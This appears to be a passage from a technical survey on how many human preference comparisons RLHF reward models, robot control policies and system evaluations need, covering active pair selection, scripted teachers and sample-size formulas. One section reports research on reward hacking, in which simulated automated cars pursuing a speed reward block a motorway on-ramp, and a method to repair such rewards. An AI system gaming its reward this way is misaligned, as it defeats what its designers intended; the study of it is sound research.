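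Cercola and colleagues combined the two ideas by choosing a promising answer, then pairing it with one that was either also strong or hard to predict in a comparison with the first. They estimated uncertainty from the final layer of a single reward model, which takes less computation than training an ensemble. With 1,400 comparisons, their best setting correctly predicted 59.7% of choices on new pairs, against 56.1% for random selection. With 3,500, it reached 63.5%, against 54.9%. The larger gap comes from a single run, in which random selection did worse than it had with 1,400 comparisons, so part of the gap may be chance. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and another reward model supplied the labels.

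### Planning the whole set

Picking the most informative pair for each prompt can produce a batch of comparisons that all provide the same information. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, scores the batch as a whole. Its most common version, D-optimal design, maximises the determinant of the total Fisher information, which shrinks the range of weights that remain plausible. In the earlier example with rude and polite answers, 99 comparisons about worked examples and one about rudeness give a determinant proportional to 99 × 1 = 99. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, so a D-optimal batch would have included far more comparisons about rudeness.

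Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they took 500 prompts with ten answers each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs, and chose 125 to 1,000 of them for an existing reward model to label. D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results, and it worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts made every method more efficient. A reward model can score such pairs as easily as any others, but a person may struggle to compare a good poem with a fair explanation of tax law.

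These calculations assume that the features in the reward model's last layer are fixed. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's textbook of the same title) warns that nobody has fully studied how accurate this approximation is for deep networks. It also describes methods that choose the rater as well as the pair to compare, because some raters are more reliable than others.

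Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal design puts effort into questions whose answers no longer matter. If the estimated gap between two answers is 2, give or take 1.5, the order is already clear. If the gap is 0.1, give or take 0.4, the order is still open, although the estimate is more precise. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

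$$\text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

This is −0.5 for the settled pair and 0.3 for the open one. In an idealised problem with 100 independent gaps, 99 equal to 1 and one equal to 0.1, a rule that uses only the margin of error needs on the order of 10,000 labels, while their rule needs on the order of 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Unlike most work in this area, the experiments used real human choices, taken from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. People had already labelled every pair, and the algorithm decided which labels to reveal, 50 at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, the new rule predicted held-out choices better than random selection, D-optimal design and three other methods. D-optimal design did well early but levelled off, while choosing the pairs closest to 50% started slowly and nearly caught up.

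Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated the new rule's picks above those of all five alternatives, though some of the confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun trained only a final layer on a frozen model with 2 billion parameters, so the benefit for a full-sized reward model is uncertain.

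### Tournaments and the best of N

A Swiss chess tournament pairs players with similar scores in each round, which avoids most of the predictable games. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) adapts this idea in a method called Swiss InfoGain. After a random first round, the method pairs items for which $p(1-p)$ is high, and it stops when no informative pairs remain. In simulations with 100 items, it needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it.

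That sevenfold saving applies to ranking a fixed list. The 100 items form only 4,950 possible pairs, so random pairing had to repeat many of them. A reward model has to score new answers to new prompts, which the simulation did not test. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present their method as a way to collect better data for a reward model, not as a replacement for one.

In best-of-$N$ labelling, the rater picks the best of $N$ answers, and the developer pairs it with a random one of the others or with the worst. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger $N$ widens the gaps the reward model learns between answers' scores. If the rejected answer is an independent random draw, the learned gap between an answer better than 90% of the candidates and one better than 50% is about $(N-1)\log(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.6 for $N=2$ and 8.8 for $N=16$.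 Wider gaps are harder for estimation errors to reverse, but the data contain fewer comparisons between middling answers.

In an experiment with a reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs made with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs, though the language model had to write twice as many answers. Whether this saves human effort depends on how people find the best answer. Pukdee and colleagues say it takes at most four comparisons to find the best of 16 answers, but a knockout among 16 has four rounds and 15 comparisons. With knockouts, 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 choices, compared with 8,192 for the ordinary pairs. Because best-of-16 labelling needs a quarter as many pairs, it saves time only if a rater can pick the best of 16 in less than four times as long as it takes to choose between two. That is plausible for small images but unlikely for long answers.

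The mix of candidate answers also affects the reward model. On a safety dataset, including more low-scoring answers improved the model, while including more high-scoring ones made it substantially worse. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the learned gap between a harmful answer and an acceptable one grows with the share of candidates that fall between them.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* also favours clear contrasts. For each prompt, 30 language models write answers, and an ensemble helps to pick two that could plausibly differ a lot in quality. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from standard methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels, although a language model did the judging. Pairs with a large gap in quality usually differ more in content and have more reliable labels, which could explain the apparent conflict with the advice to choose close pairs. A policy that learns directly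 from the pairs, as in DPO, may also benefit from training on a clearly good answer beside a clearly bad one, even if the comparison adds little to the estimate of the reward.

### Google DeepMind's online algorithm

Even a well-chosen pair is of limited use if both answers come from an outdated policy. Online methods collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, but this alone may not be enough. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove that online DPO can fail for a very long time when the starting policy almost never gives the best answer. In their example, with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.01$, every policy that online DPO produces can stay well short of the best one for about 134,000 rounds. They add a bonus for exploring answers the starting policy rarely gives.

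Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, combine online updates with ensemble disagreement. Their policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and the reward model starts from a copy of the same network. Each batch has five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, 100 ensemble members predict the rater's choice for all 120 possible pairs.
3. The rater compares the pair for which these predictions have the greatest variance, so each batch uses 64 comparisons.
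4. The algorithm updates the reward model with the 64 choices, then updates each ensemble member.
5. It updates the policy with the reward model's predictions, and the new policy writes the answers for the next batch.

The ensemble's 100 members share the reward model's main network, so together they increase the number of parameters by well under 5%. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks to the main network's score. One learns from the comparisons, and the other keeps its initial random weights so that the members' predictions still differ on answers unlike any in the data.

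For the policy update, the reward model predicts the chance $p$ that one answer beats another. The algorithm then makes the answer more or less likely in proportion to

$$p-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge". Without it, a pair with $p=0.73$ gives the better answer a push of +0.23 and the worse one a push of −0.23. With a nudge of, say, 0.02, the pushes become +0.25 and −0.21. The same update also covers pairs that no rater has seen, such as the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers.

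The nudge prevents a collapse seen in earlier online methods, whose performance rose for a while and then dropped sharply. Keeping an earlier version of the policy or slowing down the updates also avoids the collapse, but gives worse final performance. The nudge may work because making one answer less likely shifts probability to other text, some of it worse. A slight bias towards what the policy already writes would limit that shift.

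With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the algorithm matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. Offline RLHF collected all its comparisons on the starting policy's answers, then trained the reward model and the policy once.

### Online updates or better pairs?

The tenfold saving combines the effects of online training and pair selection. To separate them, Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that updates both models after every batch but picks two of the 16 answers at random. Its improvement over offline RLHF shows the effect of online training, including the nudge. The full algorithm's further improvement comes mainly from pair selection. They describe both gains as enormous but show them only as curves, without stating how many labels each change saves.

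The 2024 study estimates the reduction in feedback from selection alone, because its language model never changed. That reduction was also about tenfold, but with double Thompson sampling. The 2026 algorithm uses the greatest-variance rule, which did worse in the earlier experiments. The rule may do better now because the policy keeps improving, so fewer of the candidates are poor answers whose exact scores don't matter.

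*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), by contrast, tested active selection in online DPO and found little or no benefit over random pairs. It argues that selection has little to add because modern language models start with good judgement and supply a rich set of fresh answers. The tests covered only models with up to 7 billion parameters and one selection method, which chose prompts by entropy and then filtered pairs by reward gap. The results do not rule out a benefit from ensemble disagreement, but they suggest trying online updates with random pairs before building anything more complex.

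### The 1,000-fold projection and the offline law

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons collected by their algorithm would match a billion collected offline, a 1,000-fold gain. This figure comes from curves fitted to the win rates for each method:

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. When the number of comparisons rises 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, the matching offline number rises 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion, so the offline equivalent would have to grow roughly as $n^{2.2}$. If the exponent were 1.8, the gain at a million comparisons would be about 230-fold rather than 1,000-fold. The curve also keeps rising towards a 100% win rate, although in experiments with other RLHF methods improvement levelled off.

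A simulator made all the choices in training and testing, and also calculated the win rates. It drew each choice from the Bradley–Terry model, using a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a policy can learn one consistent set of preferences, but not whether people would like the results.

The square-root-logarithmic law from the previous section doesn't rule out such large savings, because its proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards, which isn't true of adaptive collection. If early comparisons raise the policy's average reward by two standard deviations and the spread stays the same, answers more than five standard deviations above the starting average go from one in 3.5 million to one in 740. This improvement depends on comparisons of some answers helping the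 policy to write better new ones. Under the law's assumption that the rewards of different answers are independent, the policy couldn't learn from those comparisons how to do so.

The KL divergence part of the law still applies however developers choose the pairs. A gain of five standard deviations requires the policy to move at least 12.5 nats from its starting point. The DeepMind algorithm does not limit that distance directly, because its KL penalty pulls the policy towards a moving average of its recent versions. The law is therefore consistent with the tenfold saving, but it does not support the 1,000-fold projection.

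### Where selection may not pay

Selected pairs may be harder to judge. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos note that people find it harder to tell similar items apart, and their method selects close matches. In the OpenAI summarisation study, researchers agreed on 80% of the easiest comparisons and about 65% of the hardest, so a label on a hard pair is half as useful for detecting a weak pattern. Close pairs may also take longer to read, so halving the number of comparisons might not halve the labelling time.

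Crowd labels could weaken the gains further, and lasting differences between raters are probably a greater risk than random noise. Selection still helped a great deal in the 2024 study, even though its simulator gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time. But if two groups of raters want opposite things, their labels may keep pulling the ensemble in different directions, and the algorithm could use much of its labelling budget on pairs that more labels will not settle. The size of this effect is unknown, because none of the language-model experiments that report a saving had people label pairs as the algorithm chose them.

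Data selected for one model may also suit another poorly, because the chosen pairs reflect what a particular reward model had not yet learned, and often the answers of a particular policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found a related problem across training methods. Pairing answers from a small and a large Qwen model, and assuming the large model's answer is better, produced good data for DPO but not for reward models. The datasets that the paper's own methods selected worked with several training algorithms, which is encouraging but does not show that they would suit a reward model with very different weaknesses.

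Updating the system between batches also slows collection. At 64 comparisons per batch, collecting 20,000 takes 313 rounds, and in each round the system waits for the raters and the raters wait for the update. Larger batches reduce the waiting, but the system then chooses pairs using older estimates.

Developers can limit these risks by keeping some randomness in the selection. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) learns which language model should answer each prompt. It starts with random comparisons, then draws pairs with probabilities proportional to the estimated $p(1-p)$, subject to a lower limit that gives every pair some chance of selection. If developers record those probabilities, they can later reweight the labels to resemble a random sample. They also need some random pairs for testing, because accuracy on selected pairs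 does not show how accurate a reward model is on ordinary ones. Training a second reward model on an equal number of random pairs would show whether the selection had saved any labels.

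## How many comparisons robots and other control policies have needed

A robot's movements take time to perform and to watch. Raters usually choose between short clips, but the policy selects a new action at every time step, so the reward model has to convert each preference into rewards for individual time steps.

Since a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

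$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_t r(s^A_t,a^A_t)-\sum_t r(s^B_t,a^B_t)\Bigr)$$

Here $s_t$ describes the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the policy takes. Suppose one 50-step clip shows a car staying on the road, and another shows a car that drives well for 45 steps and then runs onto the grass for five. When the rater picks the first clip, the logistic loss pushes down the rewards for all 50 steps of the other clip equally. To learn that only the steps on the grass deserve lower rewards, the model needs further comparisons in which similar good driving appears in clips that raters prefer.

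Shorter clips make it easier to find the steps that led to a person's choice, but they can end before those steps earn a reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, cite evidence that the sum of rewards in a short clip predicts people's choices less well than regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. A gripper that has just closed around a cup may have earned no reward yet, but most people would prefer it to one that has knocked the cup out of reach. The researchers therefore compare whole runs, although this makes it harder to find the steps that led to each choice.

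Recording clips also takes robot time. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used 128 to 400 runs of a real robot arm for each of four tasks. Each run can appear in many comparisons, since 128 runs form 8,128 possible pairs. But existing runs show only what earlier policies did, so a developer has to record more as the policy improves.

### The training loop

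Many simulated experiments follow a loop from *PEBBLE*, a method that Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021:

1. The policy controls the robot, and the program stores every step.
2. At regular intervals, the program draws pairs of clips from the stored steps, and a rater picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The program trains the reward model on all the comparisons so far.
4. It uses the updated reward model to recalculate the reward for every stored step.
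5. The policy trains on the stored steps with their new rewards, then controls the robot again.

Recalculating the rewards for old movements keeps them useful after the reward model changes, which saves robot time. PEBBLE also begins by rewarding the policy only for reaching unfamiliar states, which gives raters a variety of movements to compare from the start.

In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues follow PEBBLE's schedule on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. The schedule is 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 comparisons over a run of 500,000 steps. With two 50-step clips per comparison, a rater would watch as many steps as the robot takes, compared with less than 1% of steps in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues.

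### From 900 comparisons to 50

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. They used 700 human comparisons for each of a set of standard simulated robot tasks and about 5,500 for each Atari game.

Four years later, PEBBLE taught a similar one-legged robot to backflip with 50 human comparisons and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Both papers demonstrate their backflips but don't score them, so the drop from 900 to 50 does not measure how much less feedback a backflip of the same quality needs.

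Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reduced the number of comparisons needed for a new task by first training the reward model on other tasks. They used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that can be adapted with a few new examples. In Meta-World, this cut the feedback needed during training on a new task by a factor of 20. That figure excludes the data from the earlier tasks, and the saving depends on the new task having something in common with them.

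### What scripted teachers leave out

Most published label counts for robots come from a scripted teacher, or oracle, which is a program that has access to the task's true reward and picks whichever clip earned more. Researchers can use it to repeat an experiment many times at almost no cost, but labelling is easier for the program than it would be for people.

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the lowest counts. Its method selects pairs of clips with plenty of motion in clearly different directions, which people should find easier to compare. It also rewards the policy for visiting places it has seldom reached but the preference data favour. With 250 comparisons, it solved a simulated door-locking task almost every time, while other methods needed 1,000 or more. However, a script made all the choices, so the experiments did not test whether people find the selected clips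 easier to compare. The team also ran policies trained entirely in simulation on a real robot arm, where success ranged from 60% to 100% across four tasks.

A scripted teacher can detect millimetre differences that a person would miss, and it doesn't tire or skip questions. It also bases its choices on a reward that engineers have already designed for the task. If that reward gives credit for moving towards a door handle, gripping it and turning it, the script's choices pass on much of the engineers' solution. A person who only wants the door open may give less guidance about those steps.

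Wrong labels can do more damage than the noise formula from earlier sections suggests. If 10% of labels are wrong, the formula predicts that a developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels. When Cao and colleagues made 10% of the scripted labels wrong on a button-pressing task, an existing method reached only 16% success, and with 15% wrong it reached 2%. Ni and colleagues also saw performance fall sharply with 10% wrong labels. Training may amplify errors because a bad reward model leads to bad movements, which then appear in the next clips to be compared. People may also make mistakes more often than the scripted labels did in these experiments. The earlier estimate for raters of text was about 16%, although many robot clips are easier to judge.

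In the 2017 experiments, human comparisons on the simulated robots ranged from half as effective as scripted ones to equally effective. In one walking task they were more effective, apparently because people were told to prefer a robot that stayed upright. On Atari, human comparisons often did only about as well as a set of scripted ones 40% smaller. Doubling the number of scripted comparisons is therefore a reasonable first guess at how many human ones a simple movement needs, but it isn't a safe upper limit.

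### Starting from a rough reward

Engineers can often write down part of what they want, such as a reward for moving the gripper closer to an object. Cao and colleagues keep this prior reward and use comparisons to learn only a correction:

$$r(s,a)=r_0(s,a)+r'(s,a,r_0)$$

The prior reward is $r_0$, and the correction $r'$ can add or subtract at most 1 at each step. The prior can come from an engineer, from code written by a language model (GPT-5 in the tests), or from demonstrations. It guides the robot towards the object before anyone has compared any clips, so the first clips already contain relevant behaviour.

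With scripted labels, the method stayed above 85% success when the researchers cut the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 500, provided the prior came from an engineer or GPT-5. PEBBLE dropped below 60% with the same cut. The correction even overcame a prior with its sign reversed, because the correction network receives the prior's value as an input and could learn that low values went with preferred behaviour.

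In a test with human feedback, five volunteers made 400 comparisons to train a simulated arm to open a window. The residual method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, which performed poorly. The volunteers were shown each clip's cumulative reward as a reference, so their judgements were not entirely unaided.

For the tests on a real arm, the team went back to scripted labels and used them to train policies in simulation. In the hardest task, picking up an object and moving it to a target, the residual method succeeded 95% of the time after 800,000 training steps, and PEBBLE never succeeded. At 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, 800,000 steps amount to 8,000 comparisons, 20 times as many as the volunteers made.

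A prior can also be harmful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study rewards that look sensible but produce bad behaviour when a policy pursues them. In their traffic simulation, a reward for high average speed led automated cars to block a motorway on-ramp, which kept the traffic already on the motorway moving fast. Their method compares runs of the current policy with runs of a reference policy, which may be mediocre but doesn't exploit the same fault. It then learns a correction $g$ by minimising

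$$L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\overline{\bigl[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\bigr]}_{\text{prior agrees}}+\lambda_2\,\overline{\bigl[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\bigr]}_{\text{prior disagrees}}$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual logistic loss, $g(\tau)$ is the total correction to a run, and the bars denote averages. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises changes where the original reward already ranks two runs correctly. Where it ranks them wrongly, the $\lambda_2$ term favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one. In the traffic example, that means lowering the reward for blocking the ramp. Both weights shrink during training, so these assumptions matter less as comparisons accumulate.

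Across simulations of traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic policy and a small grid world, this method matched or beat learning a reward from scratch, and usually needed fewer comparisons. It also matched or beat the residual method, which had no reference policy to expose faults in the written reward. None of the tasks involved a robot. A program generated every preference label from the true reward with Bradley–Terry noise because, the researchers say, collecting so many from human experts would have cost too much. The results support starting from a written reward, but don't show how many human comparisons it would take to repair one.

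### People labelling real robots

Torne and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence from people and a real robot. Their annotators watched two complete runs of a Franka arm side by side and compared them on several qualities, such as speed, smoothness and damage, instead of giving one overall preference. For a task of moving toast onto a plate, annotators named the qualities themselves and produced 41 different labels. A vision-language model then learned to score a run on any quality described in words, and the policy learned to produce runs that scored highly on all the qualities.

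The annotators compared between 239 and 325 pairs per task. The resulting policies succeeded 75% of the time on average, against 34% for policies trained on overall preferences:

| Task | Pairs compared by quality | Success | Success with overall preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 325 | 94% | 77% |
| Plating toast | 295 | 70% | 10% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 55% | 30% |
| Placing a cube in a chosen bowl | 250 | 81% | 19% |

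The policies trained on overall preferences had 800 to 1,625 labels per task, but did hardly better than policies trained on overall preferences for only the original 239 to 325 pairs, which averaged 33%. Policies that imitated demonstrations and successful runs, with no comparisons at all, averaged 37%. Collecting more answers added almost nothing when the question was ambiguous. If one run drops the toast and the other moves it with the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, annotators may reasonably disagree about which is better overall, but they can easily say which is more hygienic.

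The bowl task exaggerates the difference, because an overall preference can't indicate which bowl the policy should use. Without that task, the averages are still far apart, at 73% and 39%. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so results for single tasks are imprecise.

Comparing by quality was also about 1.85 times faster per answer, because annotators watched each pair once and answered several questions about it. A pair with five questions therefore took about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one. For the table-setting task, 325 pairs with five questions each would take about as long as 880 overall preferences, but they produced a better policy than 1,625 overall preferences.

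Preference labels can also come from a person taking control of the robot. In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), an operator watched a real Franka arm and corrected its mistakes with a handheld controller. At each step of a correction, the program recorded the operator's action as preferred and the policy's proposed action as rejected. A few seconds of correction can therefore produce many comparisons without a separate labelling session.

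The system estimates how successful the operator's correction and the policy's current action would be, and gives the preference for the correction less influence as the policy catches up. The final policies pressed a bell in 100% of trials, pushed a ball in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%, compared with 100%, 46% and 66% for the best competing methods.

The training data included demonstrations and an automatic signal for success as well as comparisons. Without reinforcement learning from that signal, success at pressing the bell fell to 34%. Mo and colleagues show that operators intervened less often as training went on, but they don't report the number of corrections or the minutes people spent, so we can't tell from their results whether interventions take less human effort than comparing clips.

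General robot reward models could remove much of the labelling for each new task, because a developer could reuse one model instead of training another from fresh comparisons. *Robometer* and *RoboReward*, both from 2026, present models meant to score robot behaviour across many tasks. Torne and colleagues object that such models focus on progress through the task and don't account for how the robot carries it out. A progress score may match people's ratings of whether a robot got toast onto a plate, but not their ratings of whether it crushed the toast. Before relying on such a model, a developer needs some human judgements of the new task, including judgements of runs that succeed in an undesirable way.

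### Counting minutes instead of labels

The number of labels is a poor measure of human effort when some questions take much longer to answer than others. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) timed people as they trained a simulated racing car. The method first builds a learned simulator from recordings of earlier drives. A person then drives in it for about five minutes, deliberately making some mistakes, and afterwards labels clips from those drives. Mistakes made during training therefore don't send a real car off the road.

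The researchers compared three types of feedback on clips collected in this way. With single-moment labels, the person marked one moment as good, neutral or unsafe. With comparisons, the person chose between two clips. With justified comparisons, the person also said whether each clip was safe.

| Feedback | Seconds per answer | Answers for the best policy | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-moment labels | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 |
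| Comparisons | 7.09 | 500 | 59 |
| Justified comparisons | 7.88 | 500 | 66 |

Comparisons look more than four times as efficient as single-moment labels when measured by number of answers, but the total time is nearly equal. Even so, after about 20 minutes of labelling, comparisons produced much better driving for the same human time. At 7.09 seconds each, the 8,000 scripted comparisons used for the real-arm result described earlier would take a person nearly 16 hours.

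Waiting for clips can take longer than labelling them. An older method generated its own clips between rounds of feedback, taking over three minutes for each. Its safest model required 75 clips, so the person would have waited about four hours on top of 102 minutes of labelling.

Plain comparisons had no obvious effect on safety, measured by how much of each drive the car spent on the grass or kerb. Kazantzidis and colleagues explain that these comparisons can't explicitly express a safety requirement. A clip may win because the car stayed on the road or because it travelled further, and the training label is 1 in both cases. Training then widens the reward gap for both speed and safety, and the labels don't give safety priority.

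The justification for a preference changes its label. A clip that wins because the other one is unsafe still gets a label of 1, but a clip that wins for any other reason gets 0.75. For a label of 0.75, the logistic loss is lowest when the model predicts a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1. For a label of 1, a larger gap always lowers the loss. Differences in safety can therefore affect the reward much more than differences in speed, whose effect is limited.

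With 500 justified comparisons, the car slowed for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain comparisons, but it also covered less of the track. When a second person labelled the clips, the car stayed off the grass in all ten test drives, though ten drives are far too few to show that it rarely leaves the road.

The safety questions resemble the option to reject every answer in Rho and Lee's work on language models, because they ask whether each clip is acceptable. But the training label loses some of that information, because a pair of unsafe clips gets a label of 0.5, the same as a pair of equally good clips.

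The two labellers judged the same 600 pairs. At least one of them skipped 210, often because the learned simulator had produced a distorted image or the case was ambiguous. When both answered, they disagreed on only 2% of pairs that included an unsafe clip, but on 23% of the others. This pattern suits the method, because randomly changing 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips did little harm to the performance of the car trained with justifications, but its performance collapsed once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

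Harder tracks needed more labels and gave less clear results. The researchers used 1,000 comparisons (about 2.4 hours of labelling) after adding potholes and 1,500 (about 3.8 hours) after adding other cars. On the track with both hazards, lowering the label for ordinary preferences to 0.75 reduced collisions but increased contact with grass and potholes. Giving collisions a slightly lower priority than the other hazards also increased contact with potholes, because other cars sometimes knocked the learner's car into them.

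## How many judgements show that one system is preferred to another

After training, the developer usually wants to know whether people prefer the new system to the old one. Raters compare outputs from both without knowing which system produced which, and the evaluator calculates the new system's win rate. If people have no preference, the true win rate is 50%, but a small sample can easily give 45% or 55% by chance.

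The number of judgements needed depends on how much risk of error the evaluator accepts. At a significance level of 5%, the test reports a preference in only 5% of cases where none exists. With a power of 80%, it detects a real preference of the expected size 80% of the time. If the true win rate is $p$, this takes about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

independent judgements. Without a preference, the observed win rate has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$, and a result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. The second term puts the true win rate far enough past that threshold for 80% of samples to cross it. In close contests the top of the fraction is about 1.4, so $n$ is roughly 2 divided by the square of the lead over 50%. Halving the lead therefore quadruples the number of judgements.

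| True win rate | Independent judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

For a lead as large as InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3, about 15 judgements would be enough. The formula excludes ties, so if a quarter of comparisons are tied, getting 780 usable judgements takes about 1,040 comparisons.

Many evaluations compare each system with a shared baseline instead of comparing two systems directly. This is convenient when there are many systems, but both win rates then contain random error. Showing that one system's 55% win rate against the baseline differs from another's 50% takes about 1,570 judgements per system, or four times as many in total as detecting a 55% win rate in a direct comparison.

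### Many judgements from few raters

These numbers assume independent judgements, but many judgements by one person are rarely independent. If the new system writes longer answers, for example, a rater who likes detail will tend to choose it on every prompt, and a rater who likes brevity will tend to reject it. Once a rater has made several choices, another choice by that rater adds less information than one by someone new.

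If each rater makes $m$ judgements, and any two by the same rater have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the win rate is larger than the formula assumes by a factor called the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

The effective sample size is the number of judgements divided by the design effect. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits this measure to a 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish. If 20 raters make 50 judgements each, with a within-rater correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so the 1,000 judgements are equivalent to about 290 independent ones. That is enough to detect a true win rate of 60%, but far too few to detect one of 55%.

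Raters could easily differ enough in taste to produce a correlation of 0.05. That correlation would arise if their personal win rates for the new system had a standard deviation of about 11 points, with some people choosing it 40% of the time and others 60%.

If the same 20 raters keep judging, their effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 20/0.05 = 400. To get the equivalent of 780 independent judgements, a developer could collect 2,700 judgements from 54 raters (50 each) or 1,130 from 113 raters (10 each). The better choice depends on whether recruiting and training 59 more raters costs more than collecting 1,570 more judgements.

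The correction is needed because evaluators usually want to draw conclusions about people outside the panel. If a claim were only about those 20 raters, their personal tastes would be part of what the evaluator wanted to measure, and the limit of 400 would not apply.

### Why more items can't replace more raters

Prompts cause a similar problem, since one system may be better at poems and the other at tax questions. With $R$ raters, $I$ items (prompts or tasks) and $n$ judgements in total, the variance of the win rate is approximately

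$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_R^2$ measures how much the win rate varies between raters, $\sigma_I^2$ how much it varies between items, and $\sigma_E^2$ the remaining randomness in single choices. Adding items reduces the second term, and the extra judgements reduce the third, but only adding raters reduces the first. In the example with 20 raters, the first term alone gives a margin of error of almost 5 points either way, even with a million prompts. Adding raters can't make up for too few prompts either.

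Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings to find the smallest total number of human ratings needed to tell two simulated systems apart. One system's ratings matched those of people, and the other had 30% of its ratings randomly altered. In DICES, one of the datasets they used, the same 123 people rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety.

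In one simulation, the researchers drew raters separately for each conversation, which ignores each person's habits. In the other, they kept the same raters across all conversations. Both simulations used a total of 1,000 ratings. For a measure based on the average difference between the two sets of ratings, the best design was 25 conversations with 40 raters each in the first simulation, and 10 conversations with 100 raters each, the largest number tested, in the second.

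The result depends on the measure. For accuracy against the most common rating, 40 raters per item remained best, with a total of 5,000 ratings, but the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045, close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05. In another dataset, where each group of raters had labelled a batch of 20 social media comments, taking the batches into account raised the total number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500, though one rating per comment still worked best.

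The figure of 100 comes from ratings of safety and toxicity, not choices between two systems, so it is not a target for preference tests. An evaluator who wants an overall win rate can reduce the rater term by giving each of 100 people different prompts, which increases the number of raters and items together, rather than asking them all about the same prompt.

### Ranking several systems

A leaderboard usually combines comparisons of many systems by fitting a Bradley–Terry score to each system. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) used pairwise comparisons to rank seven general-purpose policies for a Franka robot arm at seven universities. In each of 612 comparisons, evaluators chose their own task and objects, then ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which. To check the ranking, they also ran the other five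 policies on every task, making 4,284 runs in all, and ranked all seven by average progress.

About 100 comparisons were enough for a ranking close to this reference. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so this is fewer than five comparisons per pair on average. So few can be enough because comparisons also provide indirect evidence about other pairs. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A probably beats C. The full set of comparisons also ranked the policies more accurately than a conventional test with 44 runs per policy on 17 fixed tasks. Atreya and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of tasks and scenes in the comparisons.

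*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used many more raters, with over 1,900 people making more than 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. The researchers drew smaller samples from this data to find how many raters were needed to closely match the full ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. They needed about 100 raters for all seven systems and about 200 for five. At the study's average of about 63 comparisons per rater, 100 raters would make roughly 6,300. With 200 raters, they also needed about 1,000 different sentences to get a stable ranking of either five or seven systems.

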